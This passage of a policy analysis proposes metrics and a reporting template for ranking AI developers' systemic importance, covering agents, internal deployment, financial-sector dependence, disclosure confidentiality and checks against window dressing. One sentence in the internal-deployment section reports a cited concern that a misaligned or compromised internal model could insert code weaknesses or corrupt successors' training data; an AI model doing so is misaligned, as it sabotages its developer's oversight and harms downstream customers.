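**Agents running at once** would capture work that user counts leave out. An agent here means a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor, without a person directing each step. Under the DSA guidance, a provider may discard automated visitors, so an agent that does the work of an entire accounts department could count as nobody. A snapshot of agents on one day would be easy to manipulate and would vary with the time of day. The yearly average is more stable, and a developer can calculate it from its logs:

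> average number running = tasks started per hour × average length in hours

A developer whose customers start 60,000 tasks an hour, each lasting ten minutes, has 10,000 agents running on average. One agent can start ten others to help it, so a developer could multiply its total by splitting up the work. Counting only the tasks that a person or a customer's system started would prevent this, but it would treat a task with ten helpers like a task with none. Developers' products differ so much in this respect that the figure should start as a memorandum item.

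For open-weight models, every column in the table is zero. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one copy may serve a million people while automated systems fetch thousands of copies that nobody uses. Companies that host open models for others could report tokens by model, which would cover commercial hosting but not private machines. The gap matters less for measuring systemic importance than for measuring popularity. If the developer went bankrupt, downloaded copies would keep working, and users would lose only future versions and fixes. Open-weight use should therefore be left out of the score.

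### Customers who can't switch

A widely used model can be easier to replace than one with fewer users. A hundred million people who ask a chatbot for recipes can switch to a rival within minutes, but a bank that has built its fraud checks around one model may need weeks. Developers can't report this dependence properly because they don't know what customers use the answers for or what those customers would do without them. The customers do know, and some in finance already have to report it.

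The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires each firm to use standard templates to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. The firm records who the supplier is, which of the firm's functions the service supports, whether the function is critical, how hard the supplier would be to replace and what would happen if the service stopped. For critical functions, it also lists important subcontractors.

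National supervisors collect the registers and pass them to the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. The authorities combine the registers and assess each supplier by how many financial firms rely on it, how large and systemically important those firms are, whether they rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. G-SIBs among a supplier's customers therefore count towards the supplier's own importance. A supplier can respond before the authorities decide. They then publish a list of the suppliers they consider critical. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but none whose main business is developing AI models.

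Reports go from firms to national supervisors to an international body, as in the bank ranking, but the firms that report are customers of the AI developers being ranked. They have little reason to raise or lower a supplier's rank, though a bank might understate how hard it would be to switch suppliers because its own supervisor reads the answer.

The United Kingdom has a similar power but has been slower to use it on AI firms. A 2023 law allows the Treasury to designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two financial regulators published the rules for such suppliers in November 2024. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, still described the designation of major AI and cloud providers in July 2026 as something commentators expected. In May 2026, the Bank, the Financial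 Conduct Authority and the Treasury reinforced existing expectations of financial firms in a joint statement on frontier AI. Financial firms' potential dependence on AI suppliers is considerable. In a survey that the Bank and the Authority published in 2024, about three-quarters of British financial firms already used AI, and roughly a sixth of the uses involved foundation models.

Shelby's account of resilience also suggests a way to quantify dependence. British financial firms must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the longest disruption they could accept. Here, a service counts as dependent on a developer if switching to another developer would take longer than the service's impact tolerance.

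In a hypothetical group of ten banks of equal size, four run a critical service on developer A's model, can switch in one day and can tolerate two days of disruption. Three use developer B's model and can also tolerate two days, but need three weeks to switch. A has more contracts, but only B has dependent banks, because its customers need longer to switch than they can tolerate disruption. A real indicator would weight the banks by size.

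The banks' answers can still be wrong when taken together. If A failed, all four of its banks would need a replacement on the same day. They might all have planned to switch to B, when B had spare capacity for only two. Shelby argues more generally that firms building on the same few models share a dependence that none of them can see alone. Whoever holds all the registers can see it if each firm names its fallback.

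Shelby also warns that a model can fail without an outage. It can keep responding on time while its answers get worse, for instance after the developer changes it. A bank has to notice this before it can start switching, so its reported switching time should include the time it needs to detect the problem.

The registers have two gaps for the purposes of a ranking. When a bank buys a developer's model through a cloud company, it signs its contract with the cloud company, and the register lists the developer further down as a subcontractor, if at all. An extra field for the developer of the underlying model would fix this. The larger gap is that DORA covers only finance. Hospitals, power companies and public agencies don't file these registers, so a developer that supplied most of a country's hospitals could look unimportant.

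### Models at work inside the company

User counts also don't show how developers use their own models. Suppose a developer has 2,000 researchers and engineers who each supervise 20 agents. Those 40,000 agents would add at most 2,000 people to a user count, which is negligible next to ChatGPT's 185.6 million. A model that the company has not released has no outside users.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions that developers should answer about their internal use of models. It focuses on models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's core systems. Earlier definitions covered only models that nobody outside the company can use, but this one also includes publicly available models if the company uses them for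 these tasks. The broader definition suits a ranking better, because releasing a model doesn't change what it does inside the company.

The questions fall into four groups: what the models can do, how the company uses them, which safeguards it has, and who governs their use. Most of the answers would be descriptions. A few would be quantities that a template could adopt:

- the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, as an average over the month before the report;
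- how long the models usually work without human steering, in seconds, minutes, hours or days;
- the share of changes to the training process for frontier models that a human expert reviews;
- roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are.

These would need tighter definitions before anyone could compare companies. Charnock and colleagues let developers measure the share of inference in FLOP, hours of chip time or tokens. If an internal model needs five times as much computing per token as the public one, and each handles half the tokens, the internal share is 50% in tokens and 83% in FLOP. A share also doesn't show the amount, so two companies could both answer 60% even if one runs a hundred times as many agents as the other.

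Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of simultaneous internal deployments but gave it a lower priority. Their four top-priority disclosures concern monitoring, safeguards, human review and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. These priorities are sensible for judging whether internal use is safe, but a ranking by size would also need the number of simultaneous deployments.

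One proposal is for companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal systems changes significantly, because these systems develop continuously and have no release date to prompt a report. A template could keep its yearly deadline and include fields for four quarterly values.

Whether internal deployment belongs in a score for systemic importance is debatable. If a developer failed, its customers would lose their service, but nobody outside the company uses the agents that work on its research. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that a misaligned or compromised internal model could insert weaknesses into code or corrupt the training data of its successors, and the results would then reach customers. That harm depends on how well the company controls its models, which is closer to riskiness than to importance. The figures on internal deployment would fit best among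 the ancillary items, outside the formula.

### Draft template lines for users and deployment

The numbering continues from the lines on computing power. Lines 4, 5 and 7 would feed the score.

| Line | Definition | Unit and period | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Users | People who sent at least one request to a general-purpose model through the group's own products and received an answer, with or without an account | People, mean of 12 monthly counts, by country | Developer |
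| 4a. Weekly users | As line 4, by week | People, mean of the year's weekly counts | Developer |
| 5. External deployment | Text that the group's models read and wrote for outside customers, including through partners; repeated input counts once | Tokens in the calendar year, which the compiler scales with a reference text | Developer, with figures from partners |
| 5a. API and partner use | The part of line 5 that reached customers through an API or a partner | As line 5 | Developer |
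| 6. Internal deployment (ancillary) | Average number of agents at work on the group's own privileged tasks | Agents, four quarterly averages | Developer |
| 6a. Access | Employees who can use unreleased models | People at each quarter-end | Developer |
| 6b. Human review | Share of changes to the training process for frontier models that a human expert reviewed | Percent, by quarter | Developer |
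| 7. Critical-sector dependence | Critical services that could not switch to another developer within their impact tolerance, weighted by the customer's size | Weighted number of services on 31 December | Customers, through their own supervisors |
| M5. Accounts and business customers | Active accounts, and organizations with a contract | Number on 31 December | Developer |
| M6. Indirect reach | Users of the 50 largest customers' products that run on the group's models | Sum of the customers' figures, without removing overlaps | Customers, through the developer |
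| M7. AI output without a request | People who saw model output that they had not asked for, such as search summaries | People, mean of 12 monthly counts | Developer |
| M8. Customers' agents | Average number of agent tasks running for outside customers | Tasks, calendar year | Developer |
| M9. Open-weight use | Text that hosting companies processed with the group's open-weight models, and downloads | Tokens and downloads, calendar year | Hosting companies and download sites |

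Line 5 counts tokens for the company that developed the model, because its failure would leave the customer without updates or support. The computing lines instead count chips for the company that controls them. Line 5 excludes hidden notes, which developers would report in the comments.

The Zalando ruling provides a useful default for missing detail. A developer that can't separate people who sent a request from people who only saw a summary would enter the larger number on line 4. It could report a lower figure later if it built a way to tell the two groups apart, so poor records would mainly disadvantage the firm that keeps them.

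Line 7 could start with finance in the EU, where the registers exist, and add other sectors as their regulators collect similar data. Until then, the compiler should mark hospitals, energy and public services as "not measured". Readers would take a zero to mean that no hospital depends on the developer, even though nobody has asked the hospitals.

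## What to keep confidential and what to publish

The draft template asks developers for more than twenty figures, and they don't all need the same protection. A user count can go on a website, as OpenAI's already does, but a list of who rents which chips from whom probably can't. Each figure can have one of four degrees of openness:

1. Only the home authority sees it. This is the national authority that receives the developer's report and checks it.
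2. Authorities share it. The home authority passes the figure to the compiler and to its counterparts abroad, under an agreement on who may use it and for what.
3. The compiler publishes it as a total or a band. The public sees a sum for the whole industry, or a range for each developer.
4. The public sees the exact figure for each developer by name.

The Basel Committee calculates banks' scores from thirteen public indicators, and the authorities keep only the underlying components and comments confidential. A fully confidential ranking of AI developers would therefore differ from the bank model.

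### What developers could lose from publication

The most obvious worry about publishing is that it could reveal trade secrets. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments, other developers and outside experts should see information about risks, incidents and safeguards. Only governments would see details of development and deployment, including usage statistics and the compute for current and upcoming training runs. That would keep most of the draft template from the public. But the proposal (three of its ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind) is for much more detailed reports, which would include a model's architecture and training methods alongside the compute. A rival could learn much less from the number of operations a company performed last year across all its experiments than from the plan for next spring's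 training run. Developers also release totals when it suits them, as OpenAI did with its 1.9 gigawatts.

Security is a better reason for secrecy, though it applies to fewer figures. Thieves could steal a model's weights, and saboteurs could attack a data center. Kolt and colleagues would disclose the locations of data centers and any known software vulnerabilities only to governments. A ranking needs neither, and a company's total in H100-equivalents doesn't reveal where the chips are.

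It is harder to decide whether authorities should pool the figures at all. SIFMA, which represents the American securities industry, argues in *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* that regulators create a risk of their own by holding many firms' data. SIFMA's members have an interest in handing over less, but every extra copy is another that could be stolen, so the home authority should pass on only what the compiler needs.

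Some developers and many of their suppliers are publicly traded, and news of a fall in users could move their share prices. Publishing all the figures at the same hour is fairer than keeping them confidential, because if only officials in ten countries saw them, many people could trade on them unfairly. Investors might also read a place on the list as a promise of government rescue, but hiding the figures wouldn't prevent that as long as the list itself was public.

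The risk of collusion is greater among five developers than among 75 banks. If three of them could track each other's computing and token volumes every month, each could limit expansion and keep prices high, knowing it would soon notice if another expanded or cut prices. Annual figures published months late would help little with this, but quarterly figures would help more, so only the authorities should see the template's quarterly values.

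Developers may also report more frankly in private. Kolt and colleagues expect them to worry about their reputation and lawsuits, and suggest shielding them from liability for what they report. The bank template has a simpler solution. A bank's total is public, but its explanation of how it estimated the total, where frankness matters most, is confidential.

Companies may ask to keep everything they report confidential. Since 2023, EU law has required data center operators to report measures such as energy efficiency and water consumption. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, secured a clause that keeps the figures for individual sites secret. According to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*, the final text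 differs from the industry's wording by only a couple of words, and freedom-of-information requests can't be used to obtain the figures. The clause covers "all information" on individual data centers, so a site's water consumption gets the same protection as a real trade secret. Euronews (2026) reported in May that 35 members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission to delete the clause.

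### What a secret ranking would lose

A developer's share depends on its rivals' figures as well as its own. A developer that sees only its own figures can't tell whether it moved up because it grew or because a rival underreported, so it can't effectively contest its rank. In a lawsuit, a court could let the developer's lawyers see the other figures in confidence, but that is a slow way to correct an ordinary mistake.

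Outsiders can also find errors in published figures. A cloud company knows how many chips it leases to a developer and would notice if the developer published half that number. However, outsiders would miss small errors and can't see how a developer divided its chip-hours between training and inference, so official checks are still needed.

Customers and investors can react only to what is published. A hospital group that learned how many other hospitals relied on its developer might sign a contract with a second developer. Some customers might instead choose the top-ranked developer because they mistake importance for quality. Explaining the difference plainly next to the ranking would reduce that risk, though probably not remove it.

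### Why secrets leak in a small industry

It is hard to publish some figures and keep others confidential when there are few firms. Suppose the compiler publishes a developer's capacity score of 2,800, which means a 28% share, and the denominator of 6.15 million H100-equivalents. Anyone can multiply 28% by 6.15 million and find that the developer has about 1.72 million H100-equivalents.

Withholding the denominator would hide each developer's capacity from the public but not from competitors. Any developer could divide its own capacity by its own score to find the denominator, then use it to calculate everyone else's capacity. Publishing only a final score, averaged over several indicators, is safer as long as most of the indicators are secret. For example, if three indicators count equally, the final score is 3,000 and two of the indicators are public at 2,500 and 4,500, anyone can calculate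 that the third is 2,000.

Industry totals can also let one developer estimate another's figure. Suppose five developers hold 60, 33, 4, 2 and 1 units of computing power, and the compiler publishes only the total of 100. The second developer can subtract its own 33 to learn that the largest holds at most 67, which is within 12% of the true figure. If outside estimates suggest that the three smallest developers together hold between 5 and 9 units, the second developer can narrow the largest's holding to between 58 and 62.

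Statistical offices have tests for this. Under the dominance rule, an office withholds a total if one firm, or a few, contributed too large a percentage of it. Statistics Netherlands gives the example of a 90% limit for a single firm and a firm that contributes 90,000 to a total of 100,000. The total passes, and anyone who used it as an estimate of the firm's figure would be 11% too high. The developers' total would pass easily because the largest developer contributes only 60%, yet the second developer can estimate the largest's figure almost as accurately.

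The p-percent rule, which the American Statistical Association also describes, deals with this by withholding a total if the second-largest contributor could subtract its own figure and estimate the largest contributor's to within p percent. The developers' total could be published if p is 10 but not if p is 15. When two companies are this dominant, a cautious compiler would often have to publish nothing.

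Bands, rounding and delay can each fix part of the problem:

- With bands of under 10, 10 to 50 and over 50 units, the public learns only that the largest developer has more than 50. If the exact total is also public, the second developer still knows that the largest has between 50 and 67, so bands need a rounded total beside them.
- If the compiler rounds the total to the nearest 20, the true total could be anywhere from 90 to 110. The second developer's upper limit for the largest rises from 67 to 77, or 28% too high. In return, any share that an outsider calculates could be off by about a tenth.
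- Delay makes a figure less useful to rivals. If a developer triples its capacity every year, a figure that is twelve months old shows only a third of what it has now. But delay does nothing for the address of a data center, which stays the same.

Two figures that seem harmless separately can also reveal a trade secret when combined. Suppose a developer publishes 5.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP of inference work and 10¹⁵ tokens for the same year. Dividing FLOP by tokens gives 5.1 × 10¹² FLOP per token. At two operations per active parameter, the developer's models average about 2.6 trillion active parameters. The estimate is rough because the template's lines for inference and tokens don't cover exactly the same use, but model size is sensitive enough that the EU's documentation form gives national authorities only a range.

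### Sharing among authorities: the data hub for large banks

Before the 2008 financial crisis, each supervisor knew roughly how much its own banks would lose if a particular firm failed, but nobody knew the combined total. *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference* (Hsu, 2023) describes an early attempt to fix this. In the mid-2000s, American officials noticed that many banks were buying protection against bad debts from the same few specialist insurers. They made a table with a row for each bank and a column for each insurer, and the totals were "eye-opening".

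The FSB later made this kind of table permanent. According to the FSB (2013), national authorities began collecting large banks' exposures to one another in a common format in March 2013. A data hub at the Bank for International Settlements holds the figures. *Overview of data on G-SIFIs* (Oung, 2013) lists each bank's top 50 exposures among the first items, with a delay of only three days. Later phases added the banks' sources of funding and more of their balance sheets.

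Supervisors receive standard reports, and anyone who wants the raw data must get prior consent. Only countries that contribute figures receive them. A governance group makes decisions unanimously, with one vote per jurisdiction. According to CEMLA (2017), figures on who owes whom go only to the contributing countries, while bodies with a wider mandate for financial stability receive anonymous or aggregated data.

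By October 2023, the hub had data on 25 G-SIBs and five other large banks from 11 jurisdictions. As an example of its value, Hsu, who then headed an American bank regulator, said that during the European debt crisis the hub's predecessor report was the only way for authorities to see banks' combined exposures to the governments in trouble. He was speaking at an anniversary event, where praise for the hub was to be expected.

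AI authorities could use the same arrangement for leases, with a row for each developer and a column for each cloud company. This would show how many developers would lose computing power if one cloud company failed. The unanimity requirement might be harder to copy, since it gives every country a veto, and the countries with the largest developers are rivals.

Starting to share confidential data could be difficult even without rivalry. The Irving Fisher Committee's *Data-sharing* (2015), a report by central bank statisticians, found that legal limits and a general reluctance to share such data hindered exchanges even between authorities in the same country. It recommends a clear legal basis for sharing, with anonymizing the data as a fallback. For AI, Article 78 of the EU's AI Act provides part of that basis.

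### Exchange and aggregation: country-by-country tax reports

Multinational groups with revenues above €750 million file a yearly report on where they earn profits, pay taxes and employ people. The group usually files with the tax authority in its home country, which shares the report with the other countries where the group operates. The reports are not public, because governments could not agree in 2015 to publish them, according to the OECD's *Anonymised and aggregated Country-by-Country reporting data*. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes statistics instead.

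Each country combines its multinational groups' reports under its own confidentiality rules and sends only the result to the OECD, so the level of detail varies widely. In the OECD's *Country-by-country reporting statistics* (2025), Germany breaks its groups' figures down by 163 jurisdictions, while the United Kingdom does so only by continent. The edition covers more than 8,700 groups from 54 countries for the 2022 financial year.

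These aggregates show broad patterns. On average, groups report 18% of their profits but only 4% of their employees in "investment hubs", places with very large foreign investment relative to their economies. But the OECD says much of the data is too aggregated to study in detail how companies shift profits. Aggregation can also fail to keep figures confidential when a country has few groups. Morocco had two, and the OECD published their average revenue of $6.8 billion. Either group could double that and subtract its own revenue to find the other's. Czechia withheld even the number of its groups.

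Most countries with a large AI developer would be in Morocco's position or worse, because a national total that covers only one developer is that developer's figure. The OECD never receives individual company reports, so it couldn't rank companies. The ranking's compiler would need those reports, so it could copy the exchange between governments but not the aggregation that follows.

### From a public list to monitoring: systemic insurers

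In July 2013, the FSB named nine insurers, including Allianz, AIG and MetLife, as globally systemically important. The next day, the news report *'Opaque and arbitrary' systemic risk methodology frustrates insurers* relayed experts' complaint that the method gave firms no guidance on how to become less risky. Woodall's *Global insurer systemic risk proposals stoke controversy* described an industry troubled by how the decisions were made and unsure how other firms could stay off the list.

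The FSB then dropped the list in stages. It named no new insurers in 2017, though its requirements still applied to the firms on the 2016 list. *Release of IAIS proposed holistic framework* (FSB, 2018) said there would be no list that year either, because the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) was making progress on a different approach. The FSB suspended the list from 2020 (FSB, 2019) and later discontinued it (FSB, 2022).

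Officially, the list ended because supervisors had come to think that looking at individual firms missed part of the risk. If many insurers make the same risky investments, they can cause trouble together even if none of them is large. IAIS's *Holistic Framework* calls the new approach "a more effective basis" for assessing that risk. Complaints about the secrecy of the method may also have weakened support for the list, but the official statements don't show it.

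The IAIS now monitors insurers in private. It collects data from individual insurers and from supervisors, and sends the FSB a yearly assessment of risks across the sector and at particular firms. When the FSB (2025) confirmed this arrangement, it kept the right to state publicly that an insurer is systemically important. It also publishes a list, based on reports from national authorities, of the insurers that have to plan for an orderly failure.

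An AI scheme could begin this way, with authorities sharing figures for a year or two before anyone publishes a rank. That would give them time to fix bad definitions without embarrassing anyone. The risk is that the public ranking is never published. If the authorities did name a company, companies would also have the insurers' old complaint, because nobody outside could see why it was named.

### A degree of openness for each figure

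The table applies these considerations to the draft template. Numbers in brackets are template lines.

| Figures | Who sees them | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data center locations, security measures, customers' contracts and individual answers about dependence | Home authority only | Attackers or rivals could use them, and the compiler doesn't need them |
| Chips by type, leases by tenant (M2), final and largest training runs (2a, M4), quarterly values | Shared among authorities | They reveal strategy, but some risks are visible only across countries |
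| Internal deployment (3a, 6, 6a, 6b) | Shared among authorities | They show how a company organizes its research and don't feed the score |
| Inference work (3) | Public, in bands | Together with tokens, the exact figure would reveal model size |
| Capacity in H100-equivalents (1), training work (2), users (4), tokens (5), critical-sector dependence (7) | Public, firm by firm | They feed the score, so firms and outsiders need them to check a rank |

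The authorities can keep the remaining memorandum items confidential until companies report them reliably. For line 7, only the overall figure for each developer should be public, because a breakdown by sector and country might show an attacker which developer a country's power companies couldn't do without.

Each inference band could be twice as wide as the one below it. A developer with 10¹⁵ tokens and an inference band of 4 to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP would reveal only that its models average between 2 and 4 trillion active parameters. The compiler would then have to publish each developer's bucket instead of its exact final score, because anyone could use the exact score to calculate the inference figure. Outsiders could still calculate the highest and lowest score a developer might have, but for a developer well inside a bucket, both scores would fall in that bucket.

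The exact public figures could be rounded to two significant digits, which changes them by at most 5%. The compiler should also use the rounded numbers in its calculation, so that outsiders work with the same inputs.

Training work is the hardest figure to classify, and Kolt and colleagues would probably keep it confidential. Developers could publish it in bands, as they would for inference, but outsiders could then check two indicators only roughly. Publishing one annual total four months after the end of the year, as banks do with their indicators, seems better. By then, some of the models produced with that computing would already be on sale.

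## Checking the reported figures

Suppose a developer reports 900,000 H100-equivalents when the correct figure is 1 million. An engineer may have forgotten a data center. The company may have assigned 100,000 chips to its advertising business, using a reading of the rules that a lawyer could defend. It may have let a lease lapse on 30 December and renewed it on 2 January, or it may have lied. The form looks the same in all four cases, and a check that catches one often misses the others.

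| Cause | What tends to catch it | What tends to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Recalculation, comparison with last year, reviewers' questions | A signed declaration, because the person who signs believes the number |
| Favorable interpretation | Tighter definitions, an auditor who examines the method | Company records that follow the same interpretation |
| Timing | Averages over a period | An audit of the year-end figure, which is true |
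| False reporting | Evidence from suppliers and other outsiders, with penalties | The template's automatic checks, because a liar can make the entries agree |

Honest errors get through even in a mature system. The Basel Committee's *Basel III risk based capital ratios increase* (2025), part of a separate exercise from the G-SIB ranking, presented results on 23 October. The Committee republished them on 18 November because one jurisdiction had sent corrected data. Favorable interpretation mostly arises from definitions, such as when a developer can choose between two methods of counting a training run. The best evidence on misreporting concerns timing.

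### What banks do at year-end

Most G-SIB indicators record a bank's position on a date the bank knows in advance. A bank that expects to finish just below a bucket threshold therefore has good reason to shrink its positions for a few days to make sure it does.

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, tested whether banks temporarily lower their year-end figures. They used confidential quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions, which held about 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives by face value. For each bank, they compared the year-end figure with those one quarter earlier and one quarter later. From 2016, when the extra capital requirements began to apply, year-end derivatives were on average 9% lower than in the neighboring quarters. The drop was 14% at banks with large trading businesses and 22% at the ten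 of these most constrained by the G-SIB rules, which were typically just below a threshold.

The paper's printed formula adds the two quarterly differences without halving them, so a bank that fell from 100 to 91 and back would score 18%. If the calculations followed that formula, the real drops were half as large as reported. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because the paper elsewhere describes a score of minus 100% as activity at least doubling, which fits an average of the two differences.

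A dip in December could have causes other than the ranking. Markets are quiet over the holidays, and banks face other levies and rules that use year-end figures. Naylor and colleagues therefore compared 15 banks that had usually been no more than 40 points below a threshold with the other 55, before and after 2016. Before 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end. Afterwards, the 55 banks kept making cuts of about that size, while the cuts by the 15 banks near a threshold grew to more than 20% in 2019.

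The first group's extra reduction was 8 percentage points after adjusting for size, type of business, capital and country. Those 15 banks held €351 trillion of derivatives, so the ranking accounted for a yearly contraction of roughly €30 trillion, about half of the year-end drop. The working paper puts the contraction at about 5% of global activity, and a later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), gives 3% to 5%. The response is large for an indicator that makes up only a fifteenth of the score.

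The gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant in 2020 and 2021. Naylor and colleagues think their method understates the effect, because it kept banks in the same group even in years when their distance from a threshold had changed. They found a bigger effect for repos, a form of short-term secured lending, but this effect of 13 percentage points was only marginally significant. Banks can unwind repos within days, so quarterly data may be too coarse to show the pattern.

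The consequences for the list could be serious. An earlier study of EU banks, which Naylor and colleagues review, recalculated scores using data from the neighboring quarters. It estimated that year-end dips had lowered the capital requirements of up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020 and had kept three of them off the list.

### Averages instead of a single day

In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the financial year for the ten indicators that measure a stock and leaving the three that measure a flow unchanged. The Committee preferred averages of daily values but also asked for views on month-end and quarter-end values.

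The frequency matters. For example, a bank might normally hold €1,000 billion of derivatives and cut them to €800 billion either for the last ten days of December or for the last two days of every month.

| Figure reported (€ billion) | One ten-day dip in December | A two-day dip every month-end |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 800 | 800 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 950 | 800 |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 983 | 800 |
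| Average of all days | 995 | 987 |

A twelve-month average of month-end values removes most of the benefit of a single dip, but a bank that repeats the dip at every month-end still gets the full benefit unless the average uses daily values.

There is some evidence that requiring daily averages changes behavior. For another capital rule, the leverage ratio, EU banks could use quarter-end positions while some other countries required daily averages. According to research that Naylor and colleagues cite, EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere did.

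Daily averages cost more to produce. The Canadian bankers' association (CBA, 2024) raised concerns about the number of new data points, especially daily averages, and favored the quarter-end values that banks already report externally. To limit the work, the Basel Committee had proposed that banks calculate the daily average themselves and submit one number a year, along with a month-end or quarter-end average to check its quality. The Committee also considered requiring daily averages only from listed banks and those near the cut-off.

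The Basel Committee published its final amendments on window dressing on 16 October 2026. Its 2024 proposal had suggested a start on 1 January 2027, after a year in which banks would report both year-end values and averages. National authorities still have to put the standard into their own rules. American regulators proposed a package in March 2026 that includes changes to the G-SIB surcharge, with comments due by 18 June, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026). A Risk.net article, *G-Sib capital surcharge*, discusses how averaging would alter the incentives of the eight American banks concerned.

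### Which AI figures could move

Banks are unusually good at window dressing because they can unwind many positions within days. An analyst quoted in Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* says that other companies may do it too, but that bank balance sheets are more dynamic than most. A developer that rents its computing power probably falls between banks and most other companies, because it can't quickly get rid of a data center but can choose when a lease starts or ends.

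Capacity is therefore the figure most at risk. A developer could let a lease lapse, open a new cluster on 2 January instead of 30 December, or briefly assign chips to work that the ranking doesn't count. Doing without a fifth of its chips for ten days would reduce its computing for the year by only about 0.5%, a small loss if it avoids a year of extra duties.

A full-year average would fix this, but it would understate the year-end share of fast-growing developers. This problem hardly affects banks, which grow much more slowly than AI developers. Suppose developer A grows steadily from 1 million to 3 million H100-equivalents during the year, while developer B has 2 million throughout. A has 60% of their combined capacity at year-end, but only 50% on a full-year average.

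A daily average over the last three months is a better compromise, and it puts A's share at 58%. If A gave up 1 million H100-equivalents for the last ten days of December, its share on 31 December would fall from 60% to 50%, but its three-month average would fall only from 58% to 57%. The draft template's capacity line should use this average instead of the value on 31 December. The memorandum item for average capacity should also use daily values instead of quarter-end values, since a developer could let a lease lapse at the end of every quarter.

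User numbers are harder to manipulate because the template averages twelve monthly counts. A free trial that brings in 60 million extra users for one month raises the average by only 5 million. A developer might still do this to impress investors, so reviewers should watch for figures that are too high as well as too low. Tokens and inference work depend mostly on what customers do, and a developer could hardly turn paying customers away for long just to lower its rank.

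Training comes in bursts, but averaging daily values doesn't help because the template already counts the year's total. A developer can only move work from one year to the next. The discussion of counting methods uses a hypothetical 90-day run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that run starts on 1 November, about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP fall in the first year and 1.0 × 10²⁶ in the second. If it starts on 1 January, all of it falls in the second. A two-year average would halve the effect on the first year's figure, but it would also lag behind growth. It seems better to keep the annual total and ask for the start and end dates of the largest run, since few developers would delay their next flagship model by two months to improve one year's ranking.

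### The home authority, the signature and the auditor

The Basel Committee notes that national authorities make the first outside check on banks' figures. An AI developer's home authority could compare each figure with the previous year's, ask about jumps and inspect samples of the underlying records. This works well against honest errors and tolerably against interpretations that favor the company, provided the authority has staff who understand chip logs. Most AI authorities would lack the knowledge that bank supervisors have gained about their banks from years of other inspections. An authority might also be lenient with a company that its government regards as a national asset.

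A signed declaration makes one senior person responsible for the figures. If false statements are penalized, as they are under the EU's AI Act, the declaration should deter outright lies and encourage the signatory to ask how staff arrived at the figures. But it doesn't address timing, because a chief financial officer can truthfully sign that the company controlled 800,000 chips on 31 December even if the number was different for most of the year. It also does little about interpretation when the definition allows more than one honest answer.

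An external auditor can go further and trace a sample of reported chip-hours back to system logs and invoices, or recount users from a sample of account records. The rules would have to specify how exact the audit must be. In the earlier example of four developers with 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, a 5% error in the largest firm's figure would move its share from 40% to 38.8%. That is about 120 points on one indicator, but only 24 points on the final score if the indicator has a fifth of the weight. A 5% tolerance might therefore be good enough for wide buckets, except for a firm close to a boundary.

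Auditors would be less useful for checking critical-sector dependence. The answers come from hospitals and banks, so the developer's auditor has no records to compare them with. The regulators of those hospitals and banks would have to check the answers instead.

### AI audits that mostly concern safety

Several new arrangements will put auditors or evaluators inside AI companies, but for a task other than checking reported figures. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, which appear to examine whether a developer follows its safety commitments. A developer could pass such an audit even if its reported user count was wrong by half.

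California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of auditors. A registry could help a home authority find qualified auditors and exclude those with conflicts of interest, but someone would still have to check the figures.

Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An audit of internal controls would help a ranking, since a company with reliable records is less likely to miscount its chips. But the accord is voluntary, and an auditor can find the controls sound without confirming the totals a company reports.

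Evaluators embedded in a developer would have the best view, because they could notice an unreported training run or an implausibly low number of internal agents, which outsiders can hardly see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators' job is to assess risk, however, and counting chips for a regulator might make the company less open with them.

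The cheapest solution may be to have one of these auditors check the reported figures too. Once an audit firm has access to a developer's systems, checking five annual totals against the template's definitions would add fairly little work. A law would have to require the check, and the auditor would need to report the result to the home authority as well as to the company paying for the audit.

### Evidence the developer doesn't control

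Suppliers' records are the strongest check against false reporting, because a developer would have to persuade another company to lie too.

**Cloud invoices** are the most direct check. If a cloud company reports leasing 600,000 chips to a developer that reports renting 450,000 from it, the authorities know that at least one form is wrong and that the gap is 150,000 chips. Both companies must use the same averaging period, or an ordinary lease that began in December will look like an error. The check is weaker when the cloud company has invested in the developer, because it then has less reason to contradict the developer's figures.

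Chip sales are better for checking the industry's total than any one developer's figure, because sales records show only the first buyer, who may lease or resell the chips. If developers and cloud companies together report more chips than manufacturers have ever sold, someone has counted chips twice. A total below sales proves little, because many chips belong to companies outside the ranking.

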